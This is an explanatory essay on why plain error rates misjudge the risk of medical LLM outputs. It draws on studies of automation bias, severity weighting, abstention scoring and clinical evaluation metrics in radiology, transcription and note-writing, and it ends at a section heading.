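People with rheumatoid arthritis usually take the drug methotrexate once a week, and taking the weekly dose every day can kill them. Suppose a model writes, "Take 10 mg of methotrexate every day." A rheumatologist would probably spot the mistake. A junior doctor might look it up or might copy it into a prescription, and a patient reading it at home has little reason to doubt it. If 1 in 20 specialists and 18 in 20 patients would miss the error, the sentence is 18 times as risky when a patient reads it as when a specialist does, assuming both groups are equally likely to act on an error they miss.

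Kempermann and colleagues found that the same advice received a lower safety rating when the judge knew that the user was vulnerable. The difference there is mostly in the severity of the harm, whereas in the methotrexate example it is in who catches the error. A model's risk can therefore change when a hospital moves it from the doctors' office to the patients' app, even if every answer stays the same.

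An output that nobody uses does no harm. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) examined the logs of 75 healthcare professionals in New York who were given AI-drafted replies to patients' messages. They used 19.4 per cent of the drafts. Changes to the prompt raised use from 12 to 20 per cent. Higher use raises the risk from any errors in the drafts, unless the same changes also make those errors rarer or easier to catch.

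Severity also depends on whether someone can undo the action. If a blood-pressure tablet is too strong and makes a patient dizzy, the doctor can lower the dose at the next appointment. But nobody can undo the removal of a healthy kidney. When an action is reversible, people get another chance to catch the error, and severity covers only the harm done before they notice it.

A person may have no chance to catch an error when an LLM acts as an agent, carrying out actions itself. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) warns that an agent's wrong judgement may become part of a chain in which the system acts, evaluates the result and plans again. If no person checks the first step, the probability that someone or something acts on the error is close to 1.

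### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation and disregard information that contradicts it. It makes errors more likely to go uncaught. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, takes its clearest estimate of this effect from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms and saw a suggested category for each, which they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to establish trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

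| Radiologists | Correct readings, right suggestion | Correct readings, wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists got more than half of the readings wrong when the suggestion was wrong. The drop in accuracy probably overstates the harm from wrong suggestions, because correct suggestions may have improved the readings used for comparison. The suggestions were also categories rather than text from an LLM.

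A more recent randomised trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, did use LLM advice. According to the newsletter AI-Rx, physicians diagnosed six cases and could consult ChatGPT's suggestions. One group's suggestions had no errors, while the other group's had errors planted in three cases. Diagnostic accuracy was 84.9 per cent in the first group and 73.3 per cent in the second. These are averages over all six cases, so if the errors didn't affect the other three cases, accuracy on the cases with planted errors was about 23 percentage points lower. The newsletter attributes the difference to "AI exposure", but both groups had access to AI, so the trial measured the effect of the errors.

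Physicians also miss errors in routine correspondence. PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal Messages?* summarises a simulation by Biro and colleagues (2025), in which 20 primary care physicians reviewed 18 drafted replies to patients. Four of the drafts contained errors, and for each of these, 13 to 15 physicians (65 to 75 per cent) failed to correct the error adequately, according to epocrates. The physicians sent 35 to 45 per cent of the faulty drafts unedited, and 75 per cent of the physicians considered the drafts safe.

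A citation can make a wrong answer harder to reject. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 physicians answer 16 dermatology questions each, first without help and then after seeing an answer with citations from CORA, a retrieval system built on the open model Llama 4 Scout. The physicians also rated whether each citation supported CORA's answer.

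In 48 cases, a physician had started with the right answer and CORA gave a wrong one. When physicians thought that none of the citations supported CORA, they kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases. When they thought at least one did, they kept it in 8 of 23. In the formula, the chance that an error got through rose from 0.08 to 0.65.

These numbers are small, and the ratings weren't assigned at random. A physician who was already starting to accept CORA's answer may have judged its citations more generously. Removing the citations might not help, because physicians who started with a wrong answer adopted CORA's right one in 93 of 121 cases when they saw support for it, but in only 17 of 50 when they didn't.

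Other evidence suggests that explanations don't reliably protect people from bad advice. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites an experiment in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and adding visual explanations did not remove the effect. In another study it cites, explanations made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis, even though some contained errors.

LLMs might make automation bias worse because their errors are fluent. A well-written sentence with a wrong dose looks like every other sentence in the letter, so it attracts less attention than a garbled one would. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* states that fluent explanations make advice seem more credible, but *Augmentation or erosion?* calls this a plausible concern that none of the studies it found had tested directly.

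Time pressure can make mistakes more severe without making people accept bad advice more often. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports an experiment in which medical experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples. In 38 of 560 assessments made with AI support, or about 7 per cent, an expert dropped a correct judgement after wrong advice from the AI. The 560 include assessments where the AI was right, so the chance of accepting wrong advice was higher than that. Experts dropped correct judgements about as often with time pressure as without it, but their estimates were further from the truth when they had to hurry.

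Human review works much better in some settings. *For the record*, a review of systems that write clinical notes from speech, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6 to 7.8 per cent, a fall of about 88 per cent. The paper adds that omissions may be especially hard to spot because the reviewer has to notice something that isn't there.

In *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, general cardiologists reported clinically significant hallucinations in 6.5 per cent of the responses from AMIE, Google's experimental medical LLM. When a cardiologist oversaw the model, they found most of the hallucinations, and there were fewer errors overall. The general cardiologists often described the hallucinations, such as assuming a patient's sex, as mild.

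Reviewers' catch rates range from roughly 30 per cent in the message simulation to nearly 90 per cent for speech-recognition notes. The tasks and errors differ too much to compare these rates directly, but a range that wide is enough to change which system is safer in the two-system example.

### One error, many users

A model that has learned a mistake about a drug may repeat it to everyone who asks, whereas a doctor with the same mistaken belief can harm only their own patients.

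A benchmark's error rate applies to a particular clinic only if the test questions come up about as often there as they do in the benchmark. A benchmark with 1,000 questions might include one about methotrexate, so a wrong answer to it adds 0.1 percentage points to the error rate. If 5 per cent of a clinic's patients ask that question, the same mistake affects one patient in 20.

The pattern of harm also depends on whether the model repeats the same mistake. Suppose 10,000 patients use a system. If each has an independent 1 per cent chance of getting dangerous advice, the number affected will almost certainly be between 70 and 130. If instead there is a 1 per cent chance that the model has learned a dangerous mistake that reaches every patient, either all 10,000 are affected or none are. The expected number is 100 in both cases, so the formula gives the same risk. But a hospital that could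 cope with 100 affected patients might not cope with 10,000, so it would also need to know the worst plausible outcome.

One advantage of repeated errors is that once somebody finds the mistake, the developer may be able to correct it for everyone, whereas 100 unrelated errors would each have to be found separately.

### Severe errors are rare

If a hospital tests 300 outputs and finds no severe error, the true rate might still be as high as 1 per cent. If p is the true rate and the outputs are independent, the chance of n outputs without a severe error is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5 per cent. For 300 outputs it is just under 1 per cent, because 0.99 multiplied by itself 300 times is about 0.05. A convenient approximation is:

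upper bound = 3 ÷ number of outputs without a severe error

To show that severe errors occur in fewer than 1 in 10,000 outputs, a tester needs about 30,000 outputs without one. The nursing system that Su and colleagues studied handled 65,417 notes in a month. At that volume, a rate of 1 per cent would mean about 650 severe errors a month, while a rate of 1 in 10,000 would mean six or seven.

Small tests can also favour the wrong system. In 300 outputs, system A from the earlier example would make about 6 errors and system B about 12. The chance of seeing no severe error would be 55 per cent for system A and 89 per cent for system B. In about half of such tests, neither system would make a severe error, and system A would usually look better because it made fewer errors overall, even though it is the more dangerous system without review.

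Few hospitals can pay experts to read 30,000 outputs, so an LLM judge would probably have to do most of the grading. The judges that Bentley and colleagues tested caught 77 to 85 per cent of the conversations with high potential for harm. If a judge catches 80 per cent of severe errors, it needs to find none in about 37,500 outputs to support the same bound of 1 in 10,000. This assumes it misses errors at random. If it always misses a particular kind, such as an omitted allergy, grading more outputs won't reveal those errors.

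Testing the dangerous situations separately needs far fewer outputs. Suppose severe errors occur only in letters about patients who take blood thinners, and these make up 2 per cent of all letters. A rate of 1 in 10,000 over all letters is then 1 in 200 among those patients, and 600 letters about them without a severe error would be enough to bound the rate at that level. But this works only if the testers know where severe errors occur, because the bound doesn't cover dangers they haven't thought of.

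### Guessing and abstaining

A model can avoid a false answer by answering "I don't know", but ordinary accuracy scores discourage this. Kalai and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, point out that right-or-wrong grading gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that guesses a stranger's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point, but no chance if it abstains. However unlikely a guess is to be correct, abstaining never gives a higher expected score.

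Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, although its rubric could rate "I don't know" below a fair answer containing a hallucination. They argue that developers who optimise for such benchmarks train their models to guess.

Their remedy is to deduct points for wrong answers. Suppose a correct answer scores 1, a wrong answer costs k, and abstaining scores 0. A model whose answer has probability p of being correct can expect this score from answering:

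p − k(1 − p)

This is above 0 when p is greater than k/(1 + k). To make answering worthwhile only above a chosen confidence t, set k/(1 + k) equal to t and solve for k:

k = t/(1 − t)

| Confidence needed to answer (t) | Penalty for a wrong answer (k) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 (ordinary grading) |
| 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 3 |
| 0.9 | 9 |
| 0.99 | 99 |

Kalai and colleagues list a penalty of 2 for a confidence threshold of 0.75, but their formula gives 3. With a penalty of 2, answering would be worthwhile above a confidence of only two-thirds. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) credits the principle to work by Chow in 1970.

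*Why language models hallucinate* (2025), OpenAI's announcement of the paper by Kalai and colleagues, shows how much the scoring rule can matter. It gives the results of two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The scores below come from applying the formula to those results.

| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| No answer | 52% | 1% |
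| Score per 100 questions, penalty 1 | −4 | −51 |
| Score per 100 questions, penalty 3 | −56 | −201 |

o4-mini has slightly higher accuracy than the other model but gives nearly three times as many wrong answers. If each wrong answer loses more than about 0.04 points, o4-mini ranks lower. With a penalty of 1 point, both models score below zero, so a program that always abstained would beat them on these questions.

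Telling a model about the penalty doesn't seem to be enough. Moon reports that Kalai and colleagues tried this with four frontier models. The models abstained more as the threshold rose, but at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9 they still scored below a program that always abstains. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) likewise reports that models kept answering as the stated penalty increased, even when their own stated confidence made abstaining the better choice.

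Moon tested 12 versions of small open models. With a threshold of 0.75, adding a line that told them to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20 to 91 per cent. But with that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed the rate by less than one percentage point. The models responded to the wording and hardly at all to the threshold. A buyer who saw only the 91 per cent might think the models were weighing the penalty.

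Penalties may work better in training. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) trained models with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and a deduction for a wrong answer. Changing the deduction changed how cautious the models were. Models trained for one fixed penalty did better than a single model meant to adapt to any penalty, so a hospital and a quiz app might need separate models.

Evaluators can also apply the penalty without telling the model. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) does this with retrieval products, using a penalty of 4, which corresponds to a threshold of 0.8. The result shows how often a product abstains as sold. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) lists two other evaluations, AA-Omniscience and FACTS, that already account for abstention. It also warns against confusing a model that lacks the knowledge to answer with one that refuses a dangerous request.

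These scores reflect risk better than accuracy does, because they rank a wrong answer below no answer. But they deduct the same amount for every wrong answer, so a wrong middle name loses as many points as a missed allergy.

They also assume that abstaining does no harm. Someone who asks whether chest pain needs an ambulance may be harmed if the model only answers "I don't know". If a correct answer scores 1, a wrong answer loses k and abstaining loses c, answering is worthwhile when the probability p of being correct is above (k − c)/(1 + k). When k is 3, raising c from 0 to 1 lowers this threshold from 0.75 to 0.5.

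### Objections

Defenders of error rates can reply that fewer errors usually mean less harm. If an update halves every type of error and nothing else changes, it also halves the risk. A large enough gap in error rates can also outweigh a difference in severity. A system with 400 errors per 1,000 outputs and system B's mix of minor and severe errors would have a severity-weighted total of 796, compared with 218 for system A.

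The study by Chanda and colleagues also gives this view some support. CORA's help corrected 110 wrong decisions and turned 23 right ones wrong. It would have done more harm than good only if the average error it introduced was more than 4.8 times as harmful as the average error it corrected.

But an update may not reduce every type of error equally. If a developer removes half of system A's minor errors, the error rate falls by 45 per cent, from 20 to 11, but the cost falls by only 4 per cent, from 218 to 209. A developer who wants a lower error rate has no reason to start with the severe errors, and minor ones may be easier to fix.

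Readers may also check less carefully as a system improves. If errors fell from 40 to 10 but the share reviewers caught fell from 80 per cent to 10 per cent, the number missed would rise from 8 to 9. Those figures are invented, and it isn't clear how often real improvements lead to more missed errors. A lower error rate is good evidence of lower risk when the difference is large and both the mix of errors and the quality of review stay about the same.

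Severity weights are subjective. Doshi, for example, set them by hand and describes them as relative rather than calibrated estimates of harm. But an error rate also has weights. It gives a missed allergy and a wrong middle name a weight of 1 each, and few doctors would defend that choice. People also don't have to agree on an exact weight. Without review, someone who thinks a severe error is 20 times as bad as a minor one and someone who thinks it is 1,000 times as bad would both choose system B. An evaluator can publish the number of errors in each class and the weight at which the ranking changes, which is 13.5 here, so that readers can apply their own weights.

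The line between minor and severe errors is a bigger problem. If a second group of raters classified 1.4 of system B's 39.6 minor errors as severe, the two systems would carry about the same risk. Raters could easily disagree that much, given how little the six radiologists agreed about which errors were significant. The objection is therefore partly valid against any single risk figure, and evaluators should test how much their ranking depends on who classified the errors.

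A general metric also can't account for the context in which a model is used. Kalai and colleagues write that penalties would ideally reflect real-world harm, but they call this impractical because the harm depends on the problem, the application and the users. They prefer to state a threshold openly, even if it is arbitrary. A developer could report results at several thresholds, and a buyer could then choose the threshold that suits the intended use.

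This objection is fair as a defence of developers, who can't put a risk figure on a model without knowing who will use it. For the same reason, buyers shouldn't treat a general score as a risk figure. A developer can publish how often each type of error occurs, including omissions. A hospital can estimate what share of errors its staff catch by planting known errors in drafts, much as Biro and colleagues tested physicians with faulty replies, and it can check its logs to see how often staff use the drafts. It would have to repeat this for each use, because the same model might draft letters for cardiologists in one department and answer patients directly in another.

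## Healthcare: high scores for dangerous text

The most direct tests of whether dangerous text gets high scores come from radiology. A radiologist examines a scan and writes a report, which other doctors use to decide on treatment. Several AI models now draft such reports. Archives of old scans include the radiologists' reports, so researchers can use these as references to calculate all the ordinary scores for the AI drafts, and can ask clinicians which errors matter.

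### Errors planted in X-ray reports

Li and colleagues found that six radiologists often disagreed about the number and significance of errors. They designed a meta-evaluation, a test of a metric itself, that doesn't depend on error counts. They had an LLM rewrite 70 chest X-ray reports, changing one aspect at a time, such as the location or size of a finding. This produced 400 pairs of original and rewritten text. Half of the rewrites contain a clinically significant error and half contain only a harmless change. Clinicians checked every pair.

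| Aspect | Significant error | Harmless change |
|---|---|---|
| Size or distance | A 3 cm mass becomes an 8 cm mass | A breathing tube "within 1 cm" of a landmark is now "within 0.9 cm" |
| Location | Rib fractures move from left to right | "Left retrocardiac opacity" becomes "opacity behind the heart on the left side" |
| Negation | "No evidence of pneumothorax" (a collapsed lung) becomes "Pneumothorax is present" | "No pleural effusion is seen" becomes "There is no definite pleural effusion" |
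| Comparison with an earlier scan | Fluid in the lungs has worsened instead of improved | "No interval change" becomes "essentially unchanged" |

Li and colleagues require three things of a good metric:

- Discrimination: reports with significant errors should get low scores.
- Robustness: reports with only harmless changes should get high scores.
- Monotonicity: scores should keep falling as errors become more severe.

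They measured the first two by averaging each metric's scores over the two halves of the dataset.

| Metric | Average with a significant error | Average with a harmless change |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 78 | 42 |
| ROUGE-L | 88 | 66 |
| BERTScore | 97 | 93 |
| AlignScore (a consistency check) | 72 | 63 |
| GREEN (an LLM that looks for clinically significant errors) | 74 | 75 |

Seven of the nine metrics in the study gave the dangerous reports (first column) a higher average score than the other half (second column), when the score should have been much lower. The other two metrics, GREEN and CheXbert (which compares reports by 14 chest conditions), scored both halves about the same.

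These averages exaggerate the problem because the harmless pairs tended to be shorter. Li and colleagues often cut them down to the changed phrase, so that shared text wouldn't raise the scores, but kept most of the surrounding report in the dangerous pairs. One changed word lowers an overlap score more in a short text than in a long one, so the harmless pairs would have scored lower even if both sets had contained the same changes. BLEU's 36-point gap doesn't show how much its scores would differ if the two kinds of change were made in the same report.

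Two of the printed examples allow a fairer comparison because each has eight words, counting "3-cm" as two. "Irregularly marginated 3-cm mass in the lingula" describes a mass in the left lung, and "ET tube within 1 cm of the carina" describes a breathing tube near the point where the windpipe divides. Changing 3 to 8 in the first and 1 to 0.9 in the second gives both a ROUGE-L of 0.875, counting each number as one word. The first change could lead to different cancer treatment, while the second makes no practical difference.

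ROUGE-L does score the dangerous text higher when the harmless change is a rewording. Moving the rib fractures to the wrong side scores 0.83, but rewording "New left retrocardiac opacity" as "New opacity behind the heart on the left side" scores only 0.31. Both phrases are short, so trimming can't explain the gap. These examples, which clinicians have checked, show the same problem as the "Start warfarin" example.

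Scores also depend on the type of error. For four aspects, Li and colleagues tested inaccuracies and omissions separately, with 40 significant errors of each type. AlignScore averaged 61 for reports with an inaccuracy but 93 for reports with an omission, because a consistency check can't test a finding that is missing. BLEU showed the opposite pattern, averaging 87 for inaccuracies and 75 for omissions. Leaving out a sentence removes many matching words and may trigger the brevity penalty, while a wrong side or size changes only one or two words. A team could use both metrics to cover more types of error.

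GREEN gave reports with significantly wrong sizes or distances an average score of 84, the highest for any type of significant error, even though its purpose is to find significant errors. Li and colleagues point out that metrics like GREEN take their error categories from the ReXVal dataset, which has no category for size. A metric designed to account for clinical significance can therefore still miss dangerous errors outside its categories.

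For the monotonicity test, they rewrote four reports at five levels of severity:

- Level 0: changes of style
- Level 1: minor factual errors with no clinical effect
- Level 2: one significant error
- Level 3: several significant errors, typically three
- Level 4: a logical contradiction within the report

Average scores should fall at every step. They fell from level 0 to level 1 and from level 2 to level 3. But on every metric they rose from level 1 to level 2, where the first significant error appears, and again from level 3 to level 4. Li and colleagues suggest that the scores reflected how much text had changed, since the harmless errors at level 1 altered more words than the single dangerous one at level 2. With only four reports per level, one unusual rewrite could also shift an average noticeably.

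The rise at level 4 may not be a fault. In the level 3 example, a report that should rule out several problems instead lists three invented findings. In the level 4 example, the report says that a catheter has been removed and later describes it as badly positioned. A doctor who notices the contradiction can call the radiologist, but nothing in the level 3 report shows that its findings are false. If readers catch most contradictions, level 4 could carry less risk than level 3.

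### Comparing reports on the same patient

Models may make different errors from the ones researchers plant. *RadEval* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used 624 real model outputs, three for each of 208 X-ray examinations. Radiologists marked the significant errors in each output, and *RadEval* compared the error counts with the metrics' scores using Kendall's τ, which compares outputs in pairs. It is −1 if the higher-scoring output always has fewer errors, 0 if there is no relationship and +1 if it always has more.

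| Metric | All 624 reports together | Only reports on the same study |
|---|---|---|
| GREEN | −0.183 | −0.195 |
| BERTScore | −0.027 (not clearly different from 0) | −0.160 |
| BLEU | 0.034 (not clearly different from 0) | −0.153 |
| ROUGE | −0.038 (not clearly different from 0) | Not given |
| CheXbert | 0.074 | Not given |

When the researchers pooled all the reports, BLEU, ROUGE and BERTScore did not correlate with the number of significant errors, and CheXbert's scores were slightly higher for reports with more of them. But among reports on the same study, higher BLEU and BERTScore values were associated with fewer significant errors.

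Both results can be true because X-ray studies differ in how easy it is to match the reference and in how many errors a model can make. Suppose one patient has many problems, which the radiologist described in stock phrases, while another has a nearly normal scan and an unusually worded report. Three models write a report for each:

| Patient | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many problems, stock phrases | BLEU 30, 3 errors | BLEU 25, 4 errors | BLEU 20, 5 errors |
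| Nearly normal, unusual wording | BLEU 15, 0 errors | BLEU 10, 1 error | BLEU 5, 2 errors |

Among the reports on each patient, a higher score always means fewer errors, so τ is −1. But every report on the first patient has a higher score and more errors than every report on the second. Pooling all six reports gives 15 pairs. In nine of them, the report with the higher score has more errors, so τ is +0.2.

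BLEU gives some indication of which of two models writes better reports when a developer runs both on the same patients. But a hospital that wants to flag individual reports as unsafe has to compare scores across different patients, and BLEU was uninformative in that analysis.

Even among reports on the same study, BLEU is only weakly related to the number of significant errors. Ignoring ties, a τ of −0.153 means that the report with the higher BLEU has fewer significant errors about 58 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. The τ for BLEU also comes from only 89 of the 208 studies, while BERTScore's comes from 188. BLEU probably gave all three reports the same score, perhaps zero, in many of the missing studies. The pooled and same-study figures for BLEU therefore cover different sets of reports, which could explain part of the difference between them.

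Some metrics can help to detect missing findings, but none of the leading ones reliably tracked invented ones. Scores from SRR-BERT, which compares reports by 55 labels, had a τ of −0.512 with significant omissions, the strongest relationship in the study. False findings are hallucinations in the sense that neither the patient's X-ray nor the reference supports them. The best metric for these was GREEN, with a τ of −0.082 that was not clearly different from zero. The best metrics for wrong locations and wrong severity did no better.

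### Two wrong words

Many systems that write medical notes start with a speech recogniser, and a note can be perfectly faithful to a transcript that is wrong. Developers usually judge speech recognisers by word error rate (WER):

WER = (wrong words + missing words + extra words) ÷ words actually spoken

Ellis, Joselowitz and colleagues (2025), in *WER is Unaware*, tested whether WER and 27 other metrics reflect clinical danger. They used 298 patient utterances from mock GP consultations and follow-up calls after cataract surgery. Two clinicians compared each correct transcript with the automatic one and judged whether the errors would cause no change in their understanding of the patient's condition, a change with minimal clinical impact, or a change with significant impact. The clinicians agreed on 79 per cent of the utterances (a kappa of 0.54) and settled the rest by discussion.

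In one consultation, a patient with shallow breathing is asked about swollen lips and a closing throat, possible signs of a life-threatening allergic reaction. In another, a patient answers a question about nausea and vomiting.

| What the patient said | What the recogniser wrote | Word errors | WER | BERTScore | Clinical impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Not throat, but I can, yeah…" | "not so but i can i yeah…" | 2 in 17 words | 0.12 | 0.97 | Significant |
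| "…no, no, been feeling fine actually" | "no no it's sitting fine actually" | 2 in 6 words | 0.33 | 0.89 | None |

Each transcript has two word errors. The dangerous one has a lower word error rate only because the patient gave a longer answer. All 28 metrics rated it the better transcript, including three that use entailment models.

Across the 278 utterances used to test the metrics, the correlation with clinical impact (absolute value of Kendall's τ) was 0.13 for BLEU-4, 0.21 for WER, 0.22 for ROUGE-L and 0.23 for BERTScore. BERTScore was barely better than the scores that only count words. The best metric was a small entailment model, at 0.42, which fits the earlier point that entailment can detect a reversed instruction even when the wording barely changes.

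All of these correlations might be higher in ordinary use, because Ellis and colleagues left out perfect transcripts and deliberately added utterances with many errors. Perfect transcripts have a WER of 0 and no clinical impact, so any reasonable metric would have scored them correctly. The sample therefore tests whether a metric can distinguish dangerous errors from harmless ones, which is harder than distinguishing good transcripts from bad ones.

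An LLM judge did much better. The researchers used a program to refine the instructions for Gemini 2.5 Pro, with the largest penalties for missing significant errors. On 50 utterances held back for testing, the judge's labels matched the agreed ones 90 per cent of the time. The two clinicians' original labels matched 94 and 80 per cent, but this comparison favours them because they settled the agreed labels themselves.

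This shows that an automatic score can take severity into account, but the result may not carry over to other models. With the same instructions, ten other models had kappas between 0.14 and 0.65, compared with 0.79 for Gemini over repeated runs. The program had refined the instructions using Gemini, which may explain part of the gap. Six of the ten authors work for Ufonia, the company that supplied the cataract calls.

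### Major errors in consultation notes

The studies discussed so far test metrics. Measuring the severity of errors in real outputs requires clinicians to read them. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) had clinicians do this on a large scale. GPT-4 wrote notes from transcripts of mock consultations in 18 experiments, most of which used 25 transcripts. Two doctors checked every sentence of each note against the transcript, and every sentence of the transcript against the note. They counted a statement as a hallucination if the transcript didn't support it, and called an error major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or management if left uncorrected.

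| | Hallucinations | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences checked | 12,999 in the notes | 49,590 in the transcripts |
| Errors | 191 (1.47%) | 1,712 (3.45%) |
| Major errors | 84 (44% of hallucinations) | 286 (17% of omissions) |
| Major errors per 100 notes | 19 | 64 |

As with the nursing notes, a low rate per sentence can mean a much higher rate per note. About 0.65 per cent of the note sentences contained a major hallucination. If these were independent, the chance that a note of 40 sentences contains at least one would be:

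1 − (1 − 0.0065)⁴⁰ ≈ 0.23

Nearly a quarter of such notes would therefore contain a hallucination that could change the patient's care. The same calculation gives 17 per cent for notes of 29 sentences, the average length in the study.

The true share was probably lower because the errors were clustered, as they were in the nursing notes. One experiment, in which GPT-4 extracted a list of facts before writing the note, produced 25 of the 84 major hallucinations in only 25 notes.

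Asgari and colleagues conclude that hallucinations are more likely than omissions to cause harm, since 44 per cent of hallucinations were major, compared with 17 per cent of omissions. That is true of a single error, but there were nine times as many omissions, so major omissions outnumbered major hallucinations by more than three to one. A hospital that used only a consistency check would be looking for hallucinations, the less common of the two kinds of major error.

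The pooled rates also combine 18 experiments, so they don't describe any one system. In one experiment clinicians wrote the notes, and another started from a deliberately flawed note. The best results were much better than the average. One version of the prompt led to one major hallucination and ten major omissions in 25 notes, and another led to two major hallucinations and no major omissions. But even with no major omissions in 25 notes, the true rate could still be as high as about 12 per cent of notes, by the approximation in the previous section. The researchers also refined and tested their prompts on the same consultations, so the best versions might do worse on new ones.

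Doctors make errors in their notes too. Asgari and colleagues cite earlier research that found about one error and four omissions in the average human-written note. Their own pooled figures work out at 0.4 hallucinations and 3.8 omissions per note. In their direct comparison, the clinicians' notes had slightly more hallucinations than GPT-4's but fewer omissions. A hospital choosing between AI-written notes and its current ones should compare the errors in both, especially major errors, which the rates from earlier research don't separate out.

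All the authors worked for Tortus AI, a company that develops such software, and the first prompts they tested came from its product. GPT-4 is now an old model, so the error rates may not apply to current systems.

### Low average harm in an emergency department

In *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, Williams, Bains and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 summarise the doctors' notes from 100 visits to a San Francisco emergency department. Specialist trainees found that only a third of the summaries had no errors. They found hallucinations in 42 per cent, omissions in 47 per cent and inaccuracies in 10 per cent.

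A senior emergency physician then rated the potential harm of every error on a scale from 0 (none) to 7 (death). The average was 0.57. Only three errors scored 4 or more, meaning they could have caused permanent harm. So, like system B in the previous section, GPT-4 made many errors, but few of them were dangerous.

But the average hides the dangerous cases. Eleven harmless errors and one potentially fatal error would average 0.58, about the same as in this study. The scale also only ranks harms, so its scores don't mean that death is seven times as bad as mild anxiety.

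The three most serious errors are therefore more informative than the average. In one, GPT-4 wrote that a patient had vertigo, probably due to a stroke, when the diagnosis was migraine. Another summary omitted that staff had activated the hospital's emergency response for strokes, and a third omitted a measurement of pressure inside the eye. Three such errors in 100 summaries are too few to estimate the rate precisely; if they occur at random, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.6 to 9 per 100. The hospital had about 202,000 eligible visits over the study period. At three errors per 100 summaries, summarizing all of those visits would have produced about 6,000 such errors before any review.

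Software had removed details from the notes to protect patients' privacy, and 15 of GPT-4's 48 hallucinations, including the stroke diagnosis, filled in these gaps. A hospital using complete notes might not see this kind of error. On the other hand, the sample included only patients who went home, and errors about patients sick enough to be admitted could do more harm. The harm ratings are less certain than the error counts, because one physician made them and the researchers added this analysis after the original study.

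Williams and colleagues found that hallucinations were less harmful on average (0.42) than omissions (0.67), whereas Asgari and colleagues found that hallucinations were more often major than omissions were. Part of this disagreement comes from how the two studies define hallucination. When a note reported a negative examination as positive, Williams and colleagues called this an inaccuracy, the category with the highest average harm (0.70). Asgari and colleagues counted such reversals as hallucinations, and they made up 30 per cent of the total.

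Their measures of severity differ too. Eleven of GPT-4's hallucinations in the emergency department were follow-up appointments with specialists that nobody had arranged. An unnecessary appointment might change a patient's management, which Asgari and colleagues would count as a major error, but cause only inconvenience, which Williams and colleagues score 1 out of 7. A finding that 44 per cent of hallucinations are major can therefore be consistent with low average harm.

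### From one AI-written note to the next

If an AI tool adds an unsupported diagnosis to a medical record, the next tool may repeat it in a summary that is faithful to its source. Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci (2026) tested how often this happens and whether ordinary scores reveal it in *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop*.

1. They took records from up to 300 hospital admissions that predate LLMs.
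2. One LLM rephrased a passage in each record without changing its meaning. This was the control version.
3. The same LLM then added a diagnosis that appeared nowhere in the record, worded as a possibility that doctors had not ruled out.
4. A second LLM summarised the hospital stay from each version of the record.
5. An LLM judge checked whether the added diagnosis appeared in the summaries.

The main summarising model repeated the diagnosis in 24.6 per cent of cases where it often accompanies the patient's real illness and in 16.1 per cent where it rarely does, excluding cases in which the control summary also mentioned it. Among five other models, the rates ranged from 5.8 to 31.2 per cent for common pairings and from 2.5 to 23.9 per cent for rare ones. The models nearly always kept the diagnosis as a possibility and hardly ever stated it as confirmed.

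The ordinary scores barely changed:

| Score for the main model's summaries | Change with a related diagnosis | Change with an unrelated diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L (out of 100) | +0.02 | −0.03 |
| BERTScore (out of 100) | −0.05 | 0.00 |
| LLM judge's accuracy rating (1 to 5) | −0.12 | −0.07 |

None of these changes is clearly different from zero. Liu and colleagues made 70 such comparisons across all the models and scores. They found two clear differences, both small, which is fewer than the three or four expected by chance alone.

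The result is stronger for ROUGE-L and BERTScore than for the judge. Only about a quarter of the summaries repeated a related diagnosis, so the averages dilute any effect on those summaries' scores. If the judge had lowered its rating by half a point for each affected summary and left the others unchanged, the average would have fallen by 0.12, which matches the observed change. The judge may therefore have detected some of the errors, but a developer couldn't have known this from the average alone.

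ROUGE-L did fall in another experiment, in which Liu and colleagues filled a quarter of each record with AI-written summaries of earlier notes. The main model's score was 0.66 points lower than when the same space held text copied from human notes, and scores fell for all seven models they tested. ROUGE-L could detect a general shift in the content of the scored summaries, but not the addition of one diagnosis that might send a patient for unnecessary tests.

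How much harm the repeated diagnoses would do is less clear. A clinician on the research team reviewed 24 pairs of summaries and judged that only 14 of the added diagnoses were unsupported by the record. Seven of these reappeared in the summary, and the clinician thought five of the seven were likely to prompt unnecessary investigations or change the patient's care. The additions were also artificial and passed through only one further summary, so the study doesn't show how often such errors arise in hospitals or whether they build up over several notes.

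### How few studies assess patient safety

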